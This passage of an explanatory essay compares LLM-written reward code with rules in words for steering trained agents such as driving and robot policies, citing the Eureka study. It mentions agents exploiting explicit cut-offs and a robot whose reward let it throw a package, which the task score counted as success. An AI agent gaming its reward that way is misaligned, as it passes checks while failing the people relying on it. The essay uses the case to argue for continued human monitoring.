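With either approach, a passenger who thinks her car drives aggressively could say so and expect a change. If a language model writes the reward code, it could turn "it weaves through traffic" into a new term for repeated lane changes. If the rule stays in words, she could add "including smooth weaving" and leave the interpretation to a model. This would reduce the skill needed to change an agent's behaviour, but it is uncertain by how much, because no experiment here has given the whole job to untrained people. The 20 people in the Eureka study only compared videos, and the Mechanical Turk workers only put existing limits into words. An engineer still had to build the simulator, choose the training algorithm and pay for many training runs.

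Reward code must define aggressive driving explicitly, as the lane-change rule does with its three-second cut-off, and an inspector can read and challenge that definition. A rule in words has no such cut-off for the agent to exploit, but it also gives the inspector nothing to measure. She can only present the model with cases and see whether its answers are sensible and consistent. Code is therefore the better choice for limits that people can state as numbers, while words may suit qualities that people recognise but can't define.

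People still need to watch the agent with either approach. Nothing prompted Eureka's program to revise its reward when the robot threw the package, because the task score counted the throw as a success. Video would have revealed that fault but not how hard the scratching robot was pressing, so someone had to think of measuring the force.
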